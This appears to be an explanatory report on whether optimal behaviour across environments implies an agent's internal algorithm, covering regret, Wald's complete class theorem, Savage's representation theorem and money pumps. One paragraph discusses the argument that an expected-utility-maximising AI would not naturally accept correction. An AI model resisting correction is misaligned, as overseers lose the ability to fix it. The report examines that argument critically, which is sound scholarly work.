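# When does being optimal across a class of environments dictate an agent's internal algorithm?

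## Behaviour, algorithms and optimality over a class of environments

Decision theory, control theory and machine learning all contain theorems showing that an agent that does well across a range of situations must have certain properties. For instance, it must act as though it had beliefs and preferences, or it must remember certain things. An agent here is anything that takes in observations and acts on them, so a thermostat, a chess program and a person all qualify. The theorems differ a good deal in their assumptions and in how much they establish about the agent's internal workings.

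AI has given arguments from behaviour to internal structure a new use. People who try to predict what very capable AI systems will be like cannot examine systems that do not exist yet, so they often argue that anything that good at getting results must have goals, or beliefs about the world, or must plan. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, asks what internal structure an agent needs to act competently under uncertainty. If a sound argument leads from competence to structure, someone should be able to state it as a theorem, which would make clear which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

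### Agents, policies and regret

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the usual framework. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward (a number that measures success), and the cycle repeats. The *history* is the record of everything so far. A *policy* maps every history to an action, or to probabilities of actions if the agent randomises. If the agent also receives a goal as input, the policy depends on the goal too. An *environment* maps every history and action to the probabilities of what the agent observes next. Leike remarks that "usually we do not distinguish between agent and policy". That is harmless in most of learning theory, but this report needs the distinction because it is about the algorithm inside the agent that produces the policy.

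Suppose an agent plays a game for ten days. Each day it opens one of two doors and sees whether there is a prize behind it. The prize is behind the same door every day, but the agent doesn't know which one at the start. The two possible environments, Left and Right, form the *environment class*, the set of environments over which the agent has to do well.

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ, and V\*(μ) is the maximum over all policies. The *regret* of π in μ is V\*(μ) − V(π, μ). In the door game, V\* is 10 in both environments, because each environment has a policy that wins every day.

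| Policy | Prizes in Left | Prizes in Right |
|---|---|---|
| Always open the left door | 10 | 0 |
| Start left, switch if it is empty | 10 | 9 |
| Start right, switch if it is empty | 9 | 10 |
| Toss a coin for the first door, then go where the prize is | 9.5 on average | 9.5 on average |
| Alternate for four days, then go where the prize is | 8 | 8 |

A *regret bound* is an upper limit on regret that holds in every environment of the class. Of the five policies, only the middle three satisfy a bound of 1.

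### Four meanings of "optimal"

The most demanding reading is that the policy is best in each environment of the class. No policy in the door game meets this standard. On the first morning the agent has seen nothing, so it must open the left door with the same probability in both environments, and any probability it uses is suboptimal in at least one of them. Leike rules out this standard for unknown environments in general, because an agent that still has to learn which environment it is in cannot already act perfectly. The standard makes sense if the agent learns this at the outset, for example from a label on one of the doors.

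A second meaning of "optimal" is best on average over the class. If Left has prior probability p and Right has 1 − p, starting left wins 10p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + p prizes on average and starting right wins 10 − p, so starting left is *Bayes-optimal* when p is at least one half. Whoever computes the average uses this prior, but nothing so far implies that the agent itself contains it.

Another reading of "optimal" is that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Statisticians call such a policy *admissible*, and it is also called *undominated* or *Pareto optimal*. The three middle policies in the table meet this definition. "Always left" does not, because starting left and switching does equally well in Left and far better in Right.

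*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) connects these two readings with a short proof. If the prior gives every environment a weight above zero, then a Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest weighted average, is undominated. A rival that did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one would have a higher weighted average, but the Bayes-optimal policy already has the highest. The result can fail if the prior gives some environment zero weight. For example, "always left" is Bayes-optimal for somebody who is certain of Left, even though it is dominated.

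The last reading requires only that the agent's average reward per day approach the best possible average as the game gets longer. Hutter calls this *self-optimizing*. The policy that alternates for four days qualifies, because its regret stays at 2 however long the game lasts, so its regret per day approaches zero. It qualifies even though starting left and switching beats it in both environments. Long-run optimality therefore lets an agent do anything for any fixed number of days. But if opening the wrong door locked both doors for good, no policy would be optimal in the long run in both environments, because one wrong first guess would forfeit all later reward. Leike calls such features traps.

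So "let the agent be optimal" can be the first line of four quite different theorems, and how strong the assumption is depends on both the class of environments and how "optimal" is defined.

### One policy, many programs

Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* distinguishes the *agent function*, the mathematical map from percept sequences to actions, from the *agent program*, which runs on a machine and computes that function. An experimenter could in principle tabulate the function by trying every sequence of percepts and recording the agent's response. The table would describe only the agent's external behaviour.

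But a table can also be the program. Pollett (2022), in a set of lecture notes, gives the recipe for a table-driven agent: add each new percept to a list, look the list up, and return the action stored there. This is a *lookup table*, a program that stores the right action for every possible input and computes nothing else. As long as there are finitely many actions and observations and the game ends at some point, any policy whatever can take this form. (If the policy randomises, the table stores probabilities.)

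Here are three programs for "start left, switch if it is empty":

- The first is a table. Counting every combination of doors and results, a ten-day game has 349,525 histories on which the agent might have to act. Only 19 of them can arise when this policy meets Left or Right, so 19 rows will do.
- The second repeats yesterday's choice if it won and changes doors if it did not.
- The third stores a probability that the prize is on the left, beginning at 0.6, revises it by Bayes' rule after each door, and opens whichever door has the better expected reward.

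In both environments the three programs open the same doors on the same days, but the first has a list, the second has a reflex, and the third has something that deserves to be called a belief.

The programs behave differently outside the class. Suppose the prize starts on the left and moves to the right on day six. The second program finds the left door empty and goes right on day seven. The third program became certain of Left after day one. An empty left door is impossible under Left, and the program now assigns probability zero to Right, the only hypothesis that predicts it, so Bayes' rule requires a division by zero. The 19-row table has no row for this history. Optimality over the original class doesn't determine what a program does in such cases, which is a large part of why people care about its internal algorithm. A full table of 349,525 rows could copy the second program on every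 history, including this one, and would still be a different program.

Testing does not settle which algorithm an agent runs either. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post from an agent-foundations fellowship, points out that a table can mimic any finite set of observed inputs and outputs, so nobody can rule one out by observation unless they know a limit on the program's length. The philosopher Ned Block made the general point in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), where he describes two systems that behave exactly alike, and would do so on any other inputs, but process information differently.

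### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like architecture?

In August 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked this question on the forum LessWrong, which now files the discussion under *Agent-Structure Problem*. He tentatively described an "agent-like architecture" as a program with a world model and a goal, which searches possible outputs for one that the model predicts will reach the goal. (In the theorems, a *world model* is usually an approximation of the probabilities with which actions lead from one state of the environment to another.) He left both halves of the question open to redefinition and mostly doubted that any pair of definitions would make the implication both true and useful.

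Garrabrant did not think the lookup table refuted his conjecture outright, because the only way to get a table that behaves like an agent might be for something with an agent's architecture to search for it. His fuller conjecture therefore allows the architecture to be in the program, in the program's causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to the observer's attention.

In Russell and Norvig's account, the sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and comes out to fetch the caterpillar. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches while she is inside, the wasp drags it back and checks the burrow again, and she will repeat this dozens of times. One can save the conjecture from this example by counting evolution as the agent, as Garrabrant was inclined to, but then we learn nothing about what is inside the wasp from a "yes" to the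 question.

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair (2024) asks under what conditions agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. This version of the question is easier to work on.

John Wentworth had by then turned the question into a research programme. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) defines a *selection theorem* as a result about what kind of agent a process such as natural selection or machine-learning training will favour in some broad class of environments. The kind of agent includes its parts, what passes between them, and how this abstract description relates to the agent's physical or computational makeup. A theorem may address only one of these aspects, and Wentworth hopes that many partial results will together narrow down what agents can be like. This requires the assumptions of the separate theorems to hold for the same agent at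 the same time.

Many selection theorems prove only that agents of one kind dominate agents of another, without covering selection itself. The claim that training will find the dominating agent is a further premise that needs its own argument.

A year later, in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) described the result he would most like to see. It would show that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process, each a distinct part that interacts with the rest of the system through a narrow interface. He warns anyone attempting the problem that "behavior equivalence gets no credit".

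In the comments under that post, Thane Ruthenis gives the intuition for why a system would need a world model. To control something far away, the system must offset everything else that acts on that thing. This takes prediction, and whatever does the predicting is a world model by definition. Alex Flint offers a program as a possible counterexample. It starts with some plan, samples a batch of possible world models, and scores each against the data. It then shifts the plan in the direction that would improve it under each model, in proportion to that model's score, and repeats the process. Flint argues that in the limit it reaches the same plan as a program that first works out its beliefs and then plans, though it will usually need more computation. It never stores an overall picture of the world. Ruthenis could answer that the picture is spread across the whole process, so how much of the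 question remains depends on whether that still counts as a world model.

Some arguments about AI depend on whether optimality dictates an agent's internal algorithm. For example, a review printed with Wentworth's 2021 post mentions the claim that corrigibility, meaning an AI's readiness to accept correction from people, does not come naturally to a system that maximises expected utility. The argument for this claim uses theorems about undominated choice to conclude that a system is such a maximiser. If those theorems describe only the system's choices, we can still use the argument to predict choices in the situations the theorems cover, but not to draw conclusions about what the system is calculating.

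### Four kinds of conclusion

It helps to sort such theorems by what they conclude.

- An *as-if result* establishes that the agent's choices match those of a certain procedure. Wentworth's example is the family of coherence theorems, on which any undominated strategy is equivalent to maximising expected utility under some probability distribution.
- A *recovery result* establishes that an outsider could compute facts about the environment from the agent's policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) has one, in which the estimate of the environment gets better as the agent copes with goals that need more planning.
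- A *memory result* establishes that the agent's internal state must differ after certain different histories. Nayebi proves that low average regret forces a memory that resembles beliefs.
- A *procedure result* establishes that the program must carry out certain steps. Computer science has a classic one, which the review of Wentworth's post recalls: a program that sorts n items by comparing them in pairs needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case.

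None of these hands you the next one down, and the door game is enough to show it.

A Bayesian with any prior of one half or more on Left would follow the policy "start left, switch if it is empty", so we can describe the agent as if it held such a prior. But we could not infer the exact prior from the policy, since every prior in that range fits, or where the prize is, since the policy is the same in both environments.

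Now suppose the builder knew the prize was on the left and made an agent that always opens the left door. An outsider who knows this policy is optimal can work out where the prize is, so recovery succeeds. But the agent could be a mechanical arm bolted to the left door, with no memory.

In the original game, an undominated agent that opens the left door first must open it again on day two if it found the prize, and open the right door if it did not. Its internal state must therefore differ between the two cases, and one bit of memory is enough for that. The bit could record the outcome of a Bayesian calculation, but it could equally be a latch that trips when the agent finds nothing behind the door.

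The step to procedures is the hardest because a premise about behaviour alone is true of every program with that behaviour, including the lookup table. Such a premise therefore cannot imply anything that is false of the table. The sorting theorem avoids this problem because its premise also restricts the program, which must work by comparing pairs.

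## The complete class theorem: undominated rules and priors

In the door game, every undominated policy in the table is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Even the coin toss is Bayes-optimal if Left and Right are equally likely. Hutter's proof starts with a prior and derives an undominated policy, so it doesn't explain why every undominated policy should have a prior. The statistician Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory in the 1940s, proved the converse, that in finite problems every undominated policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Statisticians call this the *complete class theorem* because it implies that the Bayes-optimal policies form a complete class, meaning that every policy outside the class is dominated by one inside it.

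### Wald's setting

Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, lay out Wald's framework. The world is in one of several *states*, and the agent doesn't know which. It receives an observation y, whose probability depends on the state θ, and then takes an action. The *loss* L(θ, a) measures how bad action a is in state θ. A *decision rule* δ assigns an action to every possible observation, so it is a policy under another name. Its *risk* in a state is its expected loss there:

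R(δ, θ) = Σ P(y | θ) · L(θ, δ(y)), summed over the observations y.

So each rule has a list of risks, one per state. If the loss in the door game is ten minus the number of prizes, risk equals regret. The rule "start left, switch if it is empty" then has risks (0, 1), and the coin toss has risks (½, ½).

Wald recommended listing the states, discarding the dominated rules, and choosing among the rest by some further criterion. Manski and Tetenov call discarding dominated rules uncontroversial but report no consensus on how to choose among the others. Some people minimise average risk under a prior, while others minimise the worst risk in any state. The theorem applies to whichever undominated rule they choose.

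A rule that minimises average risk under a prior also behaves as though it updated that prior. As Rougier (2015) argues in *Statistical Decision Theory*, the average risk is a sum with one term for each observation, and each term depends only on the action taken after that observation. So after each observation, the rule with the lowest average risk minimises expected loss under the posterior given by Bayes' rule.

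### The theorem and its proof

Suppose there are finitely many states, observations and actions, and the agent may randomise between rules. Then:

- A rule that is Bayes-optimal for a prior with every weight above zero is undominated.
- An undominated rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior with every weight above zero.

The first half is Hutter's result. Without the positive weights it fails, as "always left" showed.

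The second half has a geometric proof.

1. Plot each rule as a point whose coordinates are its risks in the k states. Randomising between two rules gives a point on the line between theirs, because expected losses average. The achievable points therefore form a convex set S, and since they are all mixtures of finitely many rules, S has corners and flat faces.
2. Take an undominated rule with risks r. Let Q be the set of points that would improve on r, meaning that they are no higher in any coordinate and lower in at least one. Q is convex too, and it shares no point with S, or the rule would be dominated.
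3. Two convex sets with no point in common lie on opposite sides of some hyperplane (a line if there are two states, a plane if there are three). So there are numbers a₁, …, aₖ, not all zero, for which the weighted sum of coordinates is never higher in Q than in S. Points of Q come as close to r as you like, so no point of S has a lower weighted sum than r.
4. None of these numbers is negative. Q contains points with any one coordinate as far down as you like, and a negative weight on that coordinate would push the weighted sum above anything in S.
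5. Divide the numbers by their total. They now add up to one, so they are a prior, and r has the lowest average risk under it.

This does not rule out zero weights. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) states the finite theorem with strictly positive weights, which holds because S has flat faces. Because of these faces, the directions from r into S, scaled to any length, form a closed cone that contains no improvement. A hyperplane can then pass strictly between the cone and the directions in which risk falls, so every weight is positive.

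If S has a curved edge, this can fail. A commenter on Abram Demski's post *Complete Class* (2018) gave an example. An agent announces a probability p that a coin will land heads, and loses (1 − p)² if it does and p² if it doesn't. Announcing 0 is undominated, since every other forecast does worse under tails. But a Bayesian whose probability of heads is q will announce q, so only a prior that gives heads no weight leads to announcing 0. An agent that gives heads any weight expects to lose less by announcing some small p instead of 0, because this cuts the loss under heads by about 2p and adds only p² under tails.

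A related result, which *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) calls the Wald–Pearce lemma, applies to single actions. An action is optimal under no belief if and only if some mixture of other actions is strictly better in every state.

### Which prior?

Demski illustrates the theorem with two worlds and four acts. Three of the acts each dominate the fourth, which leaves those three to consider. One is a cautious act with a payoff (higher is better) of 2 in both worlds, written (2, 2). The other two have payoffs of (1, 10) and (10, 1).

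If world one has probability p, the act (1, 10) has an expected payoff of 10 − 9p and (10, 1) has an expected payoff of 1 + 9p. The larger of these is always at least 5.5, so no prior favours (2, 2). The theorem therefore implies that some rule dominates (2, 2). One such rule is to choose between the other two acts by a fair coin toss, which has an expected payoff of 5.5 in each world. Any probability of taking (10, 1) between one ninth and eight ninths also gives an expected payoff above 2 in both worlds, so the agent can recognise the improvement without an opinion about which world it is in.

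An agent that picks (1, 10) is Bayes-optimal for every p up to one half. We can therefore infer only a range of priors from this choice, and only if we assume the agent has beliefs of this sort, since the theorem doesn't establish that it does. In Kasy's lecture slides *Statistical Decision Theory*, the prior is the slope of the frontier at the chosen point, which is the rate at which the agent could trade risk in one state for risk in another. One picks a point and then finds the prior that rationalises it.

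Kasy's example is a rule that minimises the worst-case loss. In the two worlds, a program following such a rule computes the lowest expected payoff of each mixture and picks the mixture where it is highest, which is the fair coin toss. The program contains no probabilities for the worlds, yet its choice is Bayes-optimal for p = ½. A program that maximised the product of the two expected payoffs would make the same choice. Another commenter on Demski's post brings up Nash bargaining, which maximises such a product, and says that the weights one finds for it are a rationalisation and not how the outcome came about. The commenter thinks this criticism also applies to Bayesianism, and Demski largely agrees.

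Watching the worst-case program make several choices might reveal that it isn't using a fixed prior. Suppose its next choice, in the same world, is between (1, 10) and (4, 1). It takes (4, 1) with probability ¾, which gives an expected payoff of 3.25 in each world. The only prior consistent with this assigns probability ¾ to world one. The implied prior has moved from ½ to ¾, although the agent has learned nothing about the worlds.

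But its two choices together are worth 5.5 + 3.25 = 8.75 in each world, while taking (10, 1) first and (1, 10) second is worth 11 in each, so its pair of choices is dominated when judged as one policy. The better pair is Bayes-optimal for every p from ½ to ¾, so one prior fits both choices. The theorem therefore does imply consistency across decisions if we apply it to the whole policy. It still doesn't show that the agent contains a prior, because a worst-case program that planned both choices together would also find the better pair.

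Demski gives another reason not to read the weights as beliefs: the proof doesn't depend on the states being possible worlds. If we replace the worlds with people and the payoffs with each person's utility, the same hyperplane gives each person a weight in a collective decision, much as in a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, and nobody would take those weights for degrees of belief. Even when the states are worlds, the weights depend on the units used to measure payoffs in each world. Doubling every payoff in world one lowers the prior that fits the fair coin toss from ½ to ⅓.

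### What the proof needs

The proof depends on randomisation. If the agent must choose one of the three acts without randomising, neither of the others dominates (2, 2), yet (2, 2) still isn't optimal under any prior. An agent that wants the best guaranteed payoff will then choose it.

The proof also starts from a given loss function and judges a rule by its average loss. Manski and Tetenov see no compelling reason to use only the average. The coin toss has an expected payoff of 5.5 but pays 1 half the time, so an agent that wants to avoid low payoffs may prefer a certain 2. Under their weaker standard, a rival dominates a rule only if its distribution of losses is at least as good at every level, so (2, 2) is undominated. One can reply that the payoffs are utilities, which already take the agent's attitude to risk into account. But that reply rests on axioms about preferences, so the theorem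 alone doesn't justify expected utility.

Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that the theorem assumes the agent's preferences over actions are complete (it can rank any two, or is indifferent) and transitive in each set of circumstances. If an agent can neither rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album nor call them equally good, no single number represents its loss, so the first step of the proof has no point to plot. Thornley therefore rejects using the theorem to show that an agent must maximise expected utility or else be dominated. This is right about the theorem's premises, but it leaves open whether some other argument shows that incomplete preferences put an agent at a disadvantage.

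The loss function is a bigger problem than the prior for an observer who sees only the agent's behaviour. If the observer can choose both, they can pick a constant loss, which makes every policy undominated.

Rougier adds in a footnote that preferring the dominating rule assumes that both rules take about the same resources to compute. This assumption does not hold in general for real agents. A dominated rule that takes little compute may be worth more than an undominated rule that takes a lot, and the theorem does not account for this difference.

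Finally, the states must not depend on what the agent does. Suppose the states are "burgled" and "not burgled". Leaving the door unlocked saves the bother of locking it in either state, so it dominates locking, even if locking would prevent a burglary. The usual repair is to make each state a description of how the world would respond to each act, such as "the burglar gets in only if the door is unlocked". Locking is better in that state, so leaving the door unlocked no longer dominates. Environments, as defined for the door game, already have this form, because each one fixes what follows every possible action.

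### Infinitely many states

Even in one of the simplest problems in statistics, an undominated rule may not be Bayes-optimal for any prior. Suppose an unknown quantity θ can be any real number. The agent sees one measurement x, normally distributed around θ with variance 1, and wants an estimate with a small expected squared error. Reporting x itself is undominated, but Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, note that no prior makes it Bayes-optimal. A Bayesian with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance K reports Kx/(K + 1), which shrinks x towards 0. This estimate approaches x as K grows, so reporting x is a limit of Bayes rules. Bayes' rule also gives x as the estimate under a *flat prior*, which gives intervals of equal length equal weight and therefore has an infinite total. Duanmu and Roy survey several theorems that, under fairly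 strong conditions, obtain every undominated rule as a limit of Bayes rules or from a prior with an infinite total.

However, such limits can also be dominated. In the 1950s Charles Stein showed that reporting the measurements is dominated when there are three or more unknown quantities and the loss is the total squared error. The James–Stein estimator multiplies the whole list of d measurements by 1 − (d − 2)/|x|², where |x|² is the sum of their squares. Its risk is lower whatever the true values are, even if the quantities are unrelated. For ten quantities that are all zero, its risk is 2, compared with 10 for reporting the measurements.

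A flat prior can lead to a dominated rule, even though it looks uninformative and gives weight to every region. Positive weights protect against dominance in the finite case, but that proof compares two average risks, and under a flat prior both are infinite. Knowing this hasn't changed practice much. Rougier reports that the ordinary estimator is still the leading one in applied statistics. So the existence of a dominating rule doesn't mean that people, or a training process, will move to it.

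Duanmu and Roy restore the link by enlarging the number system instead of allowing infinite totals. They use nonstandard analysis, which adds infinite numbers and *infinitesimals*, positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. They call a rule *extended admissible* if no rival beats it by some fixed margin in every state. They prove that a rule with finite risks is extended admissible exactly when, for some prior in the larger number system, its average risk is within an infinitesimal of the lowest possible. As in Wald's proof, they separate two convex sets, but they first enclose the infinitely many states in a set that behaves logically like a finite one. For the single measurement, a normal prior with infinite variance K works, since Kx/(K + 1) then differs from x by an infinitesimal.

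The James–Stein estimator dominates the rule of reporting three or more measurements unchanged, but that rule also passes this test, because the advantage of James–Stein shrinks towards nothing as the true values move away from zero. Duanmu and colleagues later showed that, if rules can be mixed, a rule is admissible in the ordinary sense, meaning undominated, exactly when it is Bayes-optimal among ordinary rules for a prior that gives every ordinary state some positive weight, possibly an infinitesimal one. The forecaster who announces 0 for heads meets this condition with a prior that gives heads infinitesimal weight. Any ordinary forecast above 0 would then add a non-infinitesimal amount to the expected loss from tails and remove only an infinitesimal amount from the expected loss from heads.

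A program that stores its probabilities as ordinary numbers could not hold such a prior. The theorem is more general than Wald's, but its prior is more clearly part of our description of the agent.

### Decisions instead of bets

Demski nevertheless thinks that the theorem is a better foundation for Bayesian decision theory than the usual betting arguments. A Dutch book argument shows that someone whose betting odds break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Demski objects that "belief is not literally the same thing as willingness to bet". Besides, losing an imaginary series of bets gives an agent no reason to change a decision it faces when nobody is offering bets. Wald's theorem is about the decision at hand, and a critic can make the point without exploiting the agent, by offering the coin toss to anyone who chooses (2, 2).

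That is an advantage, at least in finite problems. But an argument for using probabilities shouldn't assume any, and Wald's setting assumes both the probability of each observation in each state and the odds of the coin. Demski removes the first by making errors of observation part of the world. A world where it is zero degrees and the thermometer reads one is then different from a world where it is zero degrees and the thermometer reads zero. He proposes to treat the coin the same way, by splitting each world according to how the coin lands.

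Splitting each world by the coin's result gives four worlds: world 1 with heads, world 1 with tails, world 2 with heads and world 2 with tails. The cautious act pays 2 in all of them. Taking (10, 1) on heads and (1, 10) on tails pays 10, 1, 1 and 10, in that order. It no longer dominates the cautious act, because it does worse in two of the four worlds. Giving heads and tails equal weight within each original world would restore the dominance, but only by assuming a probability for the coin. Demski sketches a way around this, but it relies on a further theorem about preferences in addition to dominance.

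If we keep dividing worlds into more environments, the theorem stops constraining behaviour. The door game could have a third environment, where both doors are empty for nine days and the left one has a prize on day ten, but only for an agent that has never opened the right one. "Always left" wins that prize, and any policy that would ever switch after finding nothing risks losing it. No policy now dominates "always left", and it is Bayes-optimal for a prior with enough weight on the new environment. A class that contains such an environment for every policy rules out no behaviour, and this is provably the case when the class contains every computable environment.

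## Representation theorems: from consistent preferences to probability and utility

Wald's theorem takes the loss function as given, so it can't explain why an agent should have one. *Representation theorems* start only from the agent's preferences, meaning which of any two options it would choose. If the preferences satisfy certain axioms, there are numbers that reproduce all of them through the rule of preferring the option with the higher expected utility. The *utility* of an outcome measures how much the agent wants it, and the expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

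### Von Neumann and Morgenstern: known odds

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known of these theorems in the 1940s. It concerns *lotteries*, which give each outcome a known probability. *There are no coherence theorems* lists its four axioms, which in plain words are:

- Completeness: the agent either prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
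- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then X with a small enough risk of Z is still better than Y, and Z with a small enough chance of X is still worse than Y.

An agent satisfies all four if and only if some utility function ranks lotteries by expected utility exactly as the agent does.

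To see where the numbers come from, suppose an agent likes chocolate best, then bread, then apples. We set the utility of chocolate to 1 and the utility of apples to 0. The agent is indifferent between getting bread for certain and a lottery that gives chocolate with some probability and an apple otherwise. If that probability is 0.7, bread has a utility of 0.7. By independence, we can replace bread with this lottery inside any other lottery without changing the other lottery's rank. Every lottery is therefore equivalent to some chance of chocolate, with an apple otherwise, and that chance is its expected utility. For example, a coin toss between bread and an apple is equivalent to a 0.35 chance of chocolate, so its expected utility is 0.35.

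Assigning 1 to chocolate and 0 to apples was arbitrary. We could add a constant to all the utilities or multiply them all by a positive number without changing any choice, but any other change would alter some choice. The agent's choices therefore determine that bread is 70% of the way from apples to chocolate in utility, but they give no basis for comparing one agent's utility for chocolate with another's.

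### Savage: unknown odds

Von Neumann and Morgenstern put the probabilities into the description of the lotteries. Leonard Savage (1954) derived them from preferences, along with the utilities. His agent chooses between *acts*, each of which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. Gaifman and Liu, in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, reproduce his example of a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and no omelette if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first means some washing up but protects the other five.

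Savage, too, requires a complete and transitive ranking. His *sure-thing principle* takes the place of the independence axiom: if two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states make no difference to the choice between them. The ranking of two consequences must also stay the same whatever event the agent supposes has happened, and the agent's choice of which event to bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. The agent must prefer at least one consequence to another. The remaining axioms are technical. The main one requires that, for any strict preference between two acts, the states can be divided so finely that changing one act's consequence in any one piece does not reverse the preference.

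An agent that would rather win a prize if the egg is good than if a coin lands heads treats a good egg as more likely than heads. Comparisons with longer and longer runs of coin tosses narrow the agent's probability for a good egg down to an exact number. *Savage's Theorem with a Finite Number of States* shows that exactly one probability distribution over events, and one utility function up to the choice of zero and unit, give expected utilities that match the agent's preferences.

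### The same choices from other probabilities

The weights in Wald's theorem depended on the units of payoff in each world. Likewise, Savage's probability is unique only if each consequence has the same utility in every state. Suppose there are two states, each with probability 0.5, and an act leads to x in one and y in the other. Now halve the first state's probability to 0.25 and raise the other's to 0.75. To compensate, double all utilities in the first state and multiply those in the other by two thirds:

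0.5·u(x) + 0.5·u(y) = 0.25·[2u(x)] + 0.75·[⅔u(y)].

Every act keeps its expected utility, so every choice stays the same, and so does the agent's obedience to Savage's axioms.

Suppose a voter is 75% sure that a certain candidate will win, but expects a win to make her so miserable that money would be worth only a third as much to her. She would bet on the election exactly like someone who thinks the race is even and values money the same either way. An observer who assumes that money's value to her doesn't depend on the result will wrongly conclude that she thinks the race is even, and no further bets for money will reveal the mistake. Karni, in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, calls this assumption a convention and points out that choices can't refute it.

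The philosopher Lyle Zynda went further in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), arguing that preferences that satisfy the axioms also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we assume that the agent maximises expected utility. For instance, suppose we replace every probability p with p² and the agent weights utilities by the square root of its degree of belief. It will make the same choices as before, but its degrees of belief that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails are now ¼ each. They add up to ½, while its degree of belief that the coin will land one way or the other is still 1.

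### Every possible choice problem

The door game had an environment class with two members. For a representation theorem, the class is the set of all possible choice problems, and doing well in it means making choices that are consistent with one another. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, notes that Savage's framework covers preferences in "every conceivable comparison". Some of these comparisons involve acts that nobody could perform, such as one that produces a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten.

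Andrews wants to test language models, so he turns to theorems that need only finitely many choices. In one, by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, an agent repeatedly spends a budget on securities that each pay out in only one state. They found a condition on prices and purchases that holds exactly when some prior and some utility function (one where each extra dollar adds no more than the last) explain all the purchases. A tester can check this condition, but many priors and utility functions may fit the same purchases. So a class small enough to test no longer singles out one probability distribution, even if utility is the same in every state.

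### Money pumps

None of this shows that an agent does badly if it violates the axioms. Philosophers use *money-pump arguments* to make that case. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson imagines a job candidate with circular preferences. She prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full one. A dean charges her $20 for each swap. After three swaps she is back to her original contract and has lost $60.

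A candidate who knows what offers are coming can avoid this by refusing the second swap. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The dean first offers to let her pay $20 to keep the full professorship for good. If she refuses, he offers the associate professorship, and if she refuses that too, he offers the assistant professorship. She reasons backwards. At the last offer, she would give up the full professorship for the assistant one. Refusing the associate professorship would therefore leave her with the assistant one, so she would accept the associate professorship. Her first choice is then between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate professorship, and she pays. She could have kept the full professorship for nothing by refusing all three offers.

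Gustafsson gives money pumps against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence, but only a near money pump for continuity. His arguments depend on premises, such as that only the options still available at each step should count. He also has to rule out the reply that a contract the agent paid for is a different outcome from the same contract kept for free.

Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, thinks this is a serious difficulty if the argument is supposed to work whatever the agent cares about. Outcomes must then include everything that matters to the agent, possibly including how it reached them, so the same outcome may be unable to occur at two points in a series of offers. Schwarz suggests making the argument for an agent who cares only about money, then inferring that maximising expected utility is the right rule for everyone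 because it is the simplest rule that gets this case right. That seems reasonable, but it supports the general conclusion by an inference to the simplest hypothesis rather than a proof.

### Consistent behaviour in every decision tree

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond derived expected utility without supposing that anyone tries to exploit the agent. He considered how an agent behaves in all decision trees, which lay out sequences of choices and chance events. The agent must behave in any part of a tree as it would if that part were the whole tree. The consequences it chooses must depend only on which ones are available, not on how the tree arranges the steps towards them. Hammond proved that such an agent has a preference ordering that satisfies independence and a version of the sure-thing principle. If its behaviour is also continuous, it maximises expected utility.

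Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, illustrates the argument with a famous problem by the economist Maurice Allais. Chance draws one of 100 tickets, and people choose first between lotteries A and B, then between C and D:

| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
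| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people choose B and C. The sure-thing principle forbids this combination because tickets 1–89 make no difference within either pair, and on the other tickets A is identical to C and B to D.

Thoma imagines that Frieda, who has these preferences, chooses only after learning that the ticket is one of the last eleven. She then faces the same choice in both problems, between a certain million and a 10-in-11 chance of five million. If she takes the certain million, she ends up following D in the second problem, although she would have picked C at the start. The arrangement of the tree has changed her choice, which Hammond rules out.

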